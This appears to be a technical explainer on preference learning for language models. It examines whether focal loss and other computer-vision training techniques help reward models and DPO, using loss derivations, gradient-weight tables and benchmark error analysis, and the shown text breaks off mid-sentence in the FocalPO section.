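# Computer vision training techniques in language model preference learning: what carried over and what replicated

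## How language models learn from preferences, and where a vision technique can attach

Preference learning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Developers first train the model to predict the next word on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers to instructions, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model can then follow a request, but it has had little guidance on which of two acceptable replies people would rather read. Preference pairs provide that guidance. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another AI model has marked as preferred (chosen) over the other (rejected).

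Researchers have tried to improve this stage with five techniques that became common in computer vision: focal loss, label smoothing, mixup, contrastive objectives and curriculum learning. They are easy to borrow because the standard losses for preference pairs have the same mathematical form as the loss of a two-class image classifier. However, a borrowed technique may not serve its original purpose in preference learning, and its reported gains may not replicate.

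In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of play. Work on language models followed from 2019, and ChatGPT made the approach famous, as Lambert (2026) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, made the procedure much simpler. The developers of Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 all used it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference tuning as a stage of contrastive learning. Training recipes in 2026 use more of the available computing power for reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and preference pairs are one ingredient among several.

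### The Bradley-Terry loss

To learn from a pair, a model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every item a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item *A* to item *B* is *A*'s share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score *r*, the share becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

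The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five to both leaves it unchanged.

A reward model puts this rule to work. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of a response and returns a single score. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

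$$L_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>c</sub>* is the chosen response and *y<sub>r</sub>* is the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the margin, and its sigmoid is *p*, the reward model's probability for the labelled preference. The loss is therefore −log *p*. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

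### Direct preference optimization

DPO skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that the reinforcement learning step already had: earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood at the outset. A constant β sets the price of moving away. For any given reward, the ideal model under this goal has a known form:

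$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is *Z(x)*, which sums over every response the model could possibly write and is too expensive to calculate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so both responses in a pair share it, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss yields the DPO loss:

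$$L_{DPO} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

This is the earlier formula with a different score. A response now scores highly when the model is more likely to write it than the reference model is, and the language model serves as its own reward model.

### The image classifier underneath

Consider a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a cat. It produces a raw score *z*, and the label *t* is 1 for a cat and 0 otherwise. Its standard loss is binary cross-entropy:

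$$L = -t\log\sigma(z) - (1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

Substituting the margin for *z* and setting *t* to 1 removes the second term and leaves the Bradley-Terry loss. Using the DPO margin gives the DPO loss. The label is always 1 only because, by convention, the chosen response comes first. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the margin and changes the label to 0, but the loss stays the same.

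The loss is about one line of code, the log-sigmoid of a difference. A researcher can try an idea from vision by editing that line and leaving the rest of the training program unchanged. People have also edited it for other reasons. In Llama 2, Meta subtracted an extra term from the margin when annotators strongly preferred the chosen response. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the improvement diminished after scaling.

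The resemblance to image classification is limited, partly because people agree much less about which response is better than about whether a photograph shows a cat. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling on some older preference test sets at between 60 and 70%, because annotators disagree. The margin between two responses also doesn't show whether either is good. Unlike an image classifier, DPO bases its scores on the model's own probabilities of writing each response. The margin can grow while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further, and some of the lost probability may then go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. A change of loss that looks harmless in a classifier can therefore alter what a language model writes.

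### How hard each pair pushes

Training works by small steps along the slope of the loss, so the slope determines how much each pair matters. Write *m* for the margin. The derivative of σ(*m*) is σ(*m*)(1 − σ(*m*)), and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -\frac{\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)}{\sigma(m)} = -(1-p)$$

The minus sign means that training raises the margin. The size of the push, 1 − *p*, is the gradient weight.

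| *p* | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A pair that the model confidently ranks the wrong way gets almost ten times as much weight in the training update as one at *p* = 0.9. The ordinary loss therefore already favours hard pairs, meaning those that the model ranks wrongly or barely rightly. The weight levels off as *p* falls. Between *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.01, the loss doubles but the weight rises by only a tenth.

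This emphasis helps correct the model's mistakes, but it is harmful when the label is wrong. If an annotator marked the worse response as chosen, a good model gives that label a low *p*, so the pair pushes the model in the wrong direction at close to full strength. The formula treats such a pair the same as a correctly labelled one that the model has yet to learn. Removing the weight entirely does not solve the problem, because Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO without it and found that the language model could degenerate.

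DPO training normally starts with the model identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair begins at *p* = 0.5 with a weight of 0.5. Early in training, a *p* near 0.5 means only that the pair has not moved yet, and the pair may be subtle or obvious. Reaching *p* = 0.9 requires a margin of about 2.2. The margin is β times the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios, so with β at 0.1 the chosen response's log-ratio must be higher by about 22.

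### Five places to intervene

A training step takes pairs of responses from the data, scores the responses, compares the result with a target, and applies a weighted update to the model. Each of the five vision techniques changes a different part of this sequence.

| Part of training | In ordinary preference training | Technique that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a pair | 1 − *p* | Focal loss |
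| Target | 1, as if the label were certain | Label smoothing |
| Inputs | The two responses as collected | Mixup |
| Responses compared | One chosen, one rejected | Contrastive objectives |
| Order of the data | Shuffled at random | Curriculum learning |

The Bradley-Terry model can be extended to compare more than two items, because its formula is a softmax over two items, and softmax is the function image classifiers use to choose among many classes. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version of DPO for full rankings, based on the Plackett-Luce model, though Lambert notes that practitioners use it far less.

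The rows overlap somewhat. For instance, holding a pair back until late in training gives it a weight of zero until then. The most informative test of any of the five is therefore an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps everything else fixed.

### The benchmarks

Such tests have to detect small effects. Lambert judges that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. Most researchers measure the finished model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) calls the pairing of the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks a de facto standard.

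In AlpacaEval 2, the model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average over all instructions is the win rate. The judge tends to favor long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be concise or detailed, and its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%.

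To correct for this, they introduced the length-controlled win rate. They fitted a logistic regression that explains the judge's preferences by the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate as if both answers had been equally long. The same experiment now gave a range of 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models compared, the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p-value 0.07). The corrected rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

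Arena-Hard's 500 prompts are more demanding. Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) drew them from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries, taking two from each of 250 topic clusters. A judge model compares each answer with one from a baseline model, typically an early GPT-4, on a five-point scale. Because judges can favour an answer for its position, each pair is judged twice, once in each order. This gives 1,000 judgments per model.

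A model's win rate depends heavily on the judge, so win rates from different judges are not comparable. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-examined models that the developers of SimPO, a length-normalised relative of DPO, had trained with several preference methods and released. With GPT-4.1 as the Arena-Hard judge, all of them scored below the SFT model they were trained from, although they had scored above it on AlpacaEval 2.

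RewardBench tests reward models directly, without a judge. It contains 2,985 prompts across chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a verified better and worse response. A reward model succeeds when it scores the better response higher, so random guessing would get 50%. The overall score also includes older preference test sets at half weight. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response among four, so random guessing would get 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

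### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of those its designers could have used, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a success rate *s* on *n* independent prompts as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, and about 2.2 points on Arena-Hard, which has 500. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

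| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 |
| Standard error at a 50% win rate | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 95% interval for one model | ±3.5 | ±4.4 |
| 95% interval for the gap between two models, unpaired | ±4.9 | ±6.2 |

Published errors fit this calculation reasonably well. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports a standard error of 1.32 points, computed by the official AlpacaEval software, for a DPO model with a raw win rate of 16.77%. This is exactly what the formula predicts, and it is smaller than the error would be at a win rate near 50%. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports errors of 1.50 to 1.75 points on AlpacaEval 2. Its Arena-Hard intervals, about two points either side, are much narrower than expected from the table. Graded verdicts and two judgments per prompt explain some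 of the difference. But two judgments on the same prompt are not independent, so an interval that treats them as independent is probably too narrow. The formula is only a rough guide for the length-controlled win rate, which is calculated by regression.

Comparing two models prompt by prompt can measure the difference between them more precisely, because models tend to do badly on the same prompts and pairing removes this shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired error of a difference is usually about the same as one model's own error. The unpaired error is 1.4 times as large. If that rule held for win rates, the intervals for a gap would shrink to about ±3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and ±4.4 on Arena-Hard. Wang's main examples are tests with right and wrong answers, so applying the rule to judged win rates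 is an assumption. Pairing also requires the result for every prompt, which a table of averages does not contain.

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces sampling error further, because a model rarely writes the same answer twice. According to figures reproduced by Lambert, the Olmo 3 team found a standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval just from re-running the evaluation. The total sampling error already includes that variation, but it doesn't include variation from training. The same recipe with a different random seed produces a different model, and testing a single trained model on more prompts can't show how much the models differ.

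## Focal loss in reward models, and whether preference data has a class imbalance

Focal loss reduces the influence of examples that a model already gets right, so training concentrates on the rest. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for image models that locate and name every object in a photograph. Those models face an extreme imbalance between two classes. One argument for using focal loss in a reward model is that preference data has a similar imbalance.

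### The imbalance in object detection

A one-stage detector covers each image with about 100,000 candidate boxes and classifies each box as object or background. Perhaps one box in a thousand contains an object. Two-stage detectors, the more accurate kind in 2017, avoided this imbalance by discarding most of the background boxes in a first pass.

Most background boxes are easy to classify, but each still adds a small cross-entropy loss, and these losses add up. Suppose 100 boxes hold objects, and the detector gives their correct label a probability *p* of only 0.1. The other 99,900 boxes hold background, and the detector gives their correct label a *p* of 0.99. The background then contributes a total loss of about 1,004 and the objects about 230, so most of the loss comes from boxes the detector already classifies correctly.

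Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as *p* rises:

$$FL(p) = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

The constant γ sets how strongly easy examples are down-weighted, and γ = 0 removes the factor. With γ = 2, and ignoring α, the background in the example contributes a total of about 0.1 to the loss and the objects about 187. Objects are weighted by α and background by 1 − α, so α can give the rare class more weight, but it doesn't depend on whether a box is easy or hard.

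Lin and colleagues tested the two parts on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, using the same network throughout. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Loss | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30.2 |
| Cross-entropy with class weight (α = 0.75) | 31.1 |
| Focal loss (γ = 2, α = 0.25) | 34.0 |

The class weight added 0.9 points and the focal factor another 2.9. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0, against 32.8 for the best version of hard example mining, which trains only on the boxes with the highest loss. Adding the focal factor also lowered the best α from 0.75 to 0.25, because the factor reduced the loss from easy background boxes and the rare class no longer needed extra weight.

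Lin and colleagues ran a trained detector on about ten million background boxes and 100,000 object boxes to see where the gain came from. Raising γ hardly changed how the loss was spread among the object boxes, but it moved nearly all of the background loss onto a small fraction of hard boxes. Focal loss therefore worked mainly by suppressing the loss from the many easy examples in one class, the background.

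### What gamma does to the gradient weight

In a reward model, *p* is the probability of the labelled preference. Differentiating the focal loss with respect to the margin (leaving out α) brings in the product rule, because both the factor and the logarithm change with *p*. The resulting gradient weight is

$$w(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma}\big[(1-p) - \gamma\,p\log p\big]$$

With γ = 0 this is the Bradley-Terry weight, 1 − *p*.

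| *p* | Bradley-Terry | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

A pair at *p* = 0.1 gets nine times the weight of a pair at *p* = 0.9 under the Bradley-Terry loss, and about 380 times the weight under focal loss. Below about *p* = 0.3, focal loss has a larger gradient than the ordinary loss, although its value is lower at every *p*. Its slope is steeper there because raising *p* lowers both the logarithmic term and the modulating factor.

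A new reward model cannot yet tell the responses apart, so its pairs start near *p* = 0.5 (the middle row), where the gradient of focal loss is only 60% as large as that of the standard loss. A comparison that uses the same learning rate for both losses is therefore not quite fair.

### Why preference pairs have no majority class

For preference pairs, the classes corresponding to "object" and "background" are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". The order of the responses is arbitrary, and the loss is the same either way. A data set that always lists the chosen response first has only one label, but shuffling the order produces roughly equal numbers of both labels, and including every pair in both orders makes them exactly equal.

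A class weight therefore has nothing to correct. Give weight α to pairs whose first response is better and 1 − α to the others, and include each pair in both orders:

$$\alpha(-\log p) + (1-\alpha)(-\log p) = -\log p$$

The weight cancels, whatever its value.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. This regression has no intercept, the constant that lets a classifier favour the more common class, because anything added to both scores cancels in the difference. Object detectors do have an intercept. Lin and colleagues' first attempt to train one with cross-entropy diverged, so they set the intercept to give every box a 1% chance of being an object at the start of training.

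The symmetry argument works only if swapping the responses reverses the label. *DeepPrune* (2025) trains a language model to read two unfinished lines of reasoning and predict whether they will reach the same answer. Swapping them doesn't change the label, and about 80% of the pairs are labeled "same". *DeepPrune* uses focal loss with class weights and adds extra copies of the rarer pairs.

Focal loss can help a language model when the classes are unequal. *Dr.LLM* (2025) trains a small router that decides whether to skip, execute or repeat each layer of a language model. Its training labels include 120,956 for "execute" and only 1,457 for "repeat". With ordinary cross-entropy, the router learned to predict the dominant class, and with a class-weighted version it still failed on "repeat". It learned that class to a useful degree only with focal loss.

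### Where feedback is unbalanced

Feedback on single responses, such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down, can be very uneven because nothing forces the two kinds to arrive in equal numbers. *KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which trains a language model directly on responses marked desirable or undesirable. It gives the two classes separate weights, λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub>, and recommends choosing them by the numbers of examples, *n*<sub>D</sub> and *n*<sub>U</sub>:

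$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

If there are ten undesirable examples for every desirable one and λ<sub>U</sub> is 1, λ<sub>D</sub> should be between 10 and 15. These weights serve the same purpose as α in the detector.

In one test, KTO's developers discarded 90% of the desirable responses, set λ<sub>D</sub> to 13.33 and trained Llama-7B. The model still outperformed one trained with DPO. KTO with class weights can therefore tolerate a severe imbalance, but the comparison with DPO doesn't measure how much the weights contributed. The wrong weights can hurt performance. On balanced data, halving λ<sub>D</sub> from 1 to 0.5 cut the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5.

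Unlike focal loss, KTO has a gradient that shrinks for examples that are very hard for the model as well as for very easy ones. Its developers suggest that this may keep mislabelled feedback from doing harm, at the risk of ignoring examples that are difficult but correct.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer, have a different source of imbalance. A wrong solution often contains several correct steps before its first mistake. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, a widely used set of step labels for mathematics, were correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions were.

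Agrawal and colleagues argue that training on such labels makes models accept steps too readily. One leading model, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95.4% of correct steps on a test set but also 69.3% of incorrect ones. Not every model in the comparison showed this pattern. GenPRM-7B accepted only 52.3% of correct steps and 26.1% of incorrect ones.

Wrongly accepted steps are harmful when a system generates many solutions and keeps one that the reward model approves. Suppose half of the candidates are correct, and the reward model passes all the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones. The solution the system keeps will be correct only about 62.5% of the time, however many candidates it generates. Wrongly rejecting some correct solutions would only mean that the system had to generate more candidates.

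Agrawal and colleagues address the class imbalance by turning the step labels into pairs. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect step that follow the same partial solution, so the two classes are equal in size. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form. Further training of Qwen-PRM-7B on 12,000 such pairs cut the share of incorrect steps it accepted from 69.3% to 61.1%, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 7.1%.

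A larger experiment added artificially constructed hard examples. With ordinary step-by-step training, the model accepted 67.0% of incorrect steps and rejected 6.0% of correct ones. With paired training, and the examples ordered from easy to hard, it accepted 47.1% of incorrect steps and rejected 12.7% of correct ones. A stricter cut-off alone does not explain the difference, because the paired model had the better trade-off between the two kinds of error across a range of cut-offs. The result does not isolate the effect of pairing, because the ordering changed along with the loss.

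Other developers keep the single-step labels and rebalance them. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) tripled the cross-entropy weight of steps with errors, which made up 26% of its training steps. *Athena* (2025) repeated incorrect steps more often when training its process reward model. When the model chose the best of eight solutions, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.2% on one visual mathematics benchmark and from 46.2% to 46.4% on another. Both gains are too small to settle whether the rebalancing helped.

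### When a low probability is not a mistake

Pretraining data is imbalanced too, because some words are much more common than others. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of more than a million words of English, the 135 most frequent words make up half the text. In *MiLe Loss*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained language models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, using either cross-entropy, focal loss or a new loss of their own. The table gives each model's average accuracy on eight common-sense benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt.

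| Model size | Cross-entropy | Focal loss (γ = 1) | MiLe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 468 million | 49.14 | 49.54 | 49.93 |
| 1.2 billion | 51.69 | 52.72 | 52.48 |
| 6.7 billion | 57.59 | 57.57 | 57.97 |

Focal loss scored higher than cross-entropy in the two smaller models and the same in the largest. Almost three quarters of its one-point lead at 1.2 billion parameters came from one benchmark, BoolQ. When the prompts included one or five worked examples, the largest model did slightly worse with focal loss than with cross-entropy.

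Su and colleagues explain why focal loss may be a poor fit for next-word prediction. After "I like playing", the words "basketball", "football" and "golf" are all reasonable, so a good model divides the probability among them. Focal loss then treats whichever word came next as difficult because its probability is low. MiLe loss instead bases the weight on the whole distribution, giving more weight when the probability is spread across many words.

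Preference pairs are similarly ambiguous because people can reasonably disagree about which response is better. If nine annotators in ten prefer response *A*, the right probability for *A* is 0.9, which minimizes the average Bradley-Terry loss. Focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.69, because it discounts the nine majority labels much more than the one dissenting label. The ranking is still correct, but the reward margin falls from 2.20 to 0.82. A developer who uses the scores in reinforcement learning may care about the size of the margin as well as its sign.

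Mislabelled pairs are a further difficulty. A robust loss limits the influence of examples with large errors, and Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite. For a similar reason, *FocalPO* (2025) reverses the weighting in DPO to favour pairs the model already ranks correctly.

### InternLM2 and the excess of easy pairs

Preference data has no majority class, but it can contain too many easy pairs. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of open language models, gives this as the reason for adapting focal loss. The developers trained their reward model on up to 2.4 million preference pairs and wanted to keep it from overfitting to the easy ones.

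The Bradley-Terry loss already limits the influence of easy pairs. It takes five pairs at *p* = 0.9, or fifty at *p* = 0.99, to match the weight of one undecided pair at *p* = 0.5. Easy pairs can therefore dominate training only if they greatly outnumber the rest. With focal loss at γ = 2, it would take about 103 pairs at *p* = 0.9. The InternLM2 developers do not say how many of their pairs were easy, and their account of the reward model includes no ablation of the loss. They also trained for only one pass through the data, which itself limits overfitting.

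*Focal Reward* (2026) applies the idea behind focal loss to reinforcement learning in which a list of criteria determines the reward. It shifts weight towards the criteria that are hard for the model, and reports better results than fixed weights without doing worse on easy criteria. This supports concentrating on what remains to be learned, but the method was tested on criteria rather than preference pairs.

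InternLM2's focal ranking loss is

$$L_{ranking} = -\Big(1 - 2\max\big(0,\; p - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^{\gamma}\log p$$

with γ set to 2. When *p* is 0.5 or less, the maximum is zero, the factor is 1 and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss remains. A wrongly ranked pair is thus left alone. When *p* is above 0.5, the factor becomes (2(1 − *p*))<sup>γ</sup>, which at γ = 2 gives exactly four times the original focal loss.

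The loss is continuous at *p* = 0.5, but its slope is not. The gradient weight jumps from 0.50 at a tie to about 1.19 just above it, then falls to 0.65 at *p* = 0.6 and 0.012 at *p* = 0.9. A pair that the model barely ranks correctly therefore gets more weight than one it ranks completely wrongly, whose weight can never exceed 1. The InternLM2 loss gives pairs more weight than the Bradley-Terry loss does between about *p* = 0.5 and 0.69, and less above that.

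When annotators are evenly split between two responses, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at *p* = 0.5, which matches the split. The InternLM2 loss is lowest at about 0.61 or 0.39, so it trains the model to favor one response even though the annotators as a group don't.

InternLM2 adds a separate penalty on the scores themselves:

$$L_{penalty} = -\big(\log(s+5) + \log(5-s)\big)$$

where *s* is the score of a response. The penalty is lowest at zero and rises without limit as the score approaches −5 or 5. The developers multiply it by 0.02, so it has little effect until a score is close to either boundary. They wanted reward models from different training runs to produce scores on a similar scale, so that they would not have to readjust the reinforcement learning settings each time. The ranking loss can't provide this on its own, because it depends only on differences between scores. The penalty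 has nothing to do with easy and hard pairs.

### The Skywork-Reward comparison

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared focal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss in an ablation in *Skywork-Reward*. They trained reward models from Gemma-2-27B on about 80,000 preference pairs, using eight losses, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
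| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| InternLM2 variant | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy on each score | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

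Focal loss averaged 0.2 points lower than Bradley-Terry, entirely because it scored 1.5 points lower on Chat. It scored 0.4 points higher on both Chat Hard and Reasoning and tied on Safety. Liu and colleagues write that the Bradley-Terry loss "consistently outperforms" the alternatives, which is true on average but not in every category.

The average in this table is the unweighted mean of the four category scores. With RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, its standard error is at least 0.43 points for a model with these scores, however the prompts are divided among the categories. If we treat two models' scores as independent, the 95% interval for the gap between them extends at least 1.2 points in each direction. Focal loss could therefore be a point better than Bradley-Terry or more than a point worse. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would probably narrow the interval.

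Variation between training runs adds to this, and the ablation reports no repeated runs. The closest thing to a measure of it is a retraining by Liu and colleagues. After learning that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with RewardBench, they removed the affected pairs and trained the 27B model again with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its average rose by 0.5 points, with changes of −1.5 on Chat Hard and +2.0 on Reasoning. This is not a pure measure of noise, because the data had changed slightly and the new run used early stopping. Still, the retraining changed the average more than replacing Bradley-Terry with focal loss or the InternLM2 variant did.

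The comparison found no gain from focal loss, but it could not have detected a small one. It is also not a very direct test of InternLM2's reason for using the loss, because Liu and colleagues had already filtered their data. In the safety portion, they left out ordinary pairs that an early reward model already handled well. Of the adversarial pairs, they kept only those that an earlier version had ranked correctly, because they found that training on the full set harmed general performance more than it helped safety. This filtering removed some of the easy pairs that focal loss would suppress and some of the hard pairs that it would emphasise.

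Liu and colleagues also misdescribe the InternLM2 variant when they call it focal loss "with penalty" and say that an additional penalty discourages predictions close to a tie. The penalty in InternLM2 is a separate term that limits the scores, and their formula omits it. The factor in the ranking loss is not a penalty, because it can only reduce the loss or leave it unchanged. They are partly right about the effect, since the jump in the gradient does push the model away from ties.

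The printed formula also subtracts the chosen response's score from itself, so the margin would always be zero and the model could not learn. The model scored 93.4, so the code must have used a different formula, and this is presumably a misprint. If the code otherwise matches the description, the result applies to InternLM2's ranking loss without its score penalty.

Hinge loss has zero gradient with respect to the margin once the margin passes a set threshold, and a constant gradient below it. It therefore ignores easy pairs even more completely than focal loss does. It scored 93.3. Lin and colleagues also tried a hinge loss in object detection, applied to *p* rather than the margin, and found it too unstable to give meaningful results.

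Dividing the margin by a temperature gave 93.7. Lin and colleagues tested a similar loss in their appendix, replacing the focal factor with a rescaled margin, and obtained an average precision of 33.9, compared with 34.0 for focal loss. They concluded that the exact formula was not crucial as long as it reduced the weight of well-classified examples. Both formulas improved on cross-entropy by about three points in the detector but finished within 0.2 points of the ordinary loss in the reward model, as one would expect if easy examples did not dominate the preference data.

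Only cross-entropy on each score gave a result far outside the likely noise. The Chat score fell to 74.9. This loss treats every chosen response as a positive example and every rejected response as a negative one, so the classes are perfectly balanced. But it doesn't use the difference between the two scores, so the model must learn an absolute standard that holds across all prompts. In this experiment, keeping the comparison within each prompt mattered much more than how the loss weighted easy and hard pairs.

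### AdaJudge and the missing control

A more recent reward model uses focal loss and reports clear improvements. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs with the loss

$$L = -w_m(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p + \text{a term for the routing network}$$

The weight *w<sub>m</sub>* grows with the strength of the annotators' preference. The routing network is part of AdaJudge's main innovation, a new way to turn a language model's internal states into a score. Most reward models use only the state at the last token, whereas AdaJudge refines the states and then combines three summaries of them.

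The focal term is milder than Lin and colleagues' version, with γ between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the model. At these values, a pair at *p* = 0.1 gets between 21 and 43 times the weight of a pair at *p* = 0.9, compared with 380 times at γ = 2. The loss also divides the margin by a temperature of 1.2 or 1.3, which further changes the weighting.

With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, AdaJudge scored 71.1 on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, while versions that used a single fixed summary scored 67.3. Miao and colleagues gave these baselines the same starting model, data and training objective, including focal loss, so the comparison isolates the new architecture well but doesn't measure the effect of focal loss. Their ablations changed how the model combined the summaries and whether it refined the internal states, again with focal loss throughout. Measuring its contribution would require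 training the same model with γ set to zero and *w<sub>m</sub>* and the temperature unchanged.

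## Focal loss in direct preference optimization, and why its weighting was reversed

FocalPO adapted focal loss to DPO in January 2025 but reversed its weighting to favour pairs the model already ranks correctly. Its developers had read that DPO seldom corrects wrongly ranked pairs, even though its loss gives those pairs the most weight.

### How rarely DPO corrects a ranking

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a language model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common preference data sets.

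Length accounts for part of this. Every additional token lowers a response's probability, and people often prefer the longer response. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated a version of the score that averages over tokens. On a set of pairs with several human votes each, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% without this correction and 54% with it. The SFT version of Zephyr, which had no preference training, scored 41.5% and 54.5%. With at most 1,000 pairs, the half-point differences between the two models are well within sampling error, so DPO had no visible effect on the rankings.

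Chen and colleagues ran DPO on three models (GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B) with Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. In the Pythia run, they followed 1,000 training pairs. The loss fell steadily and most margins grew. But when the held-out loss reached its lowest point, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched to the right one. Longer training corrected more of them, but by then the model was overfitting.

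The cause is the reference model. Let *c* be the head start that the reference model gives the rejected response, measured as a difference in log-probability. The DPO margin can then be written as

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi(y_r|x)} + c\right)$$

The chosen response becomes more probable than the rejected one only when the logarithm is positive, which requires a margin above β*c*. Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen response starts 20 units behind, which is not unusual, since a few dozen extra tokens can produce that deficit. The margin then has to reach 2, where *p* is 0.88 and the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen response starts 50 units behind, *p* has to reach 0.993, where the weight is only 0.007. DPO therefore gives many pairs little weight long before their order changes.

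Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. If a share α of people prefer the chosen response, the ideal model under the DPO goal satisfies

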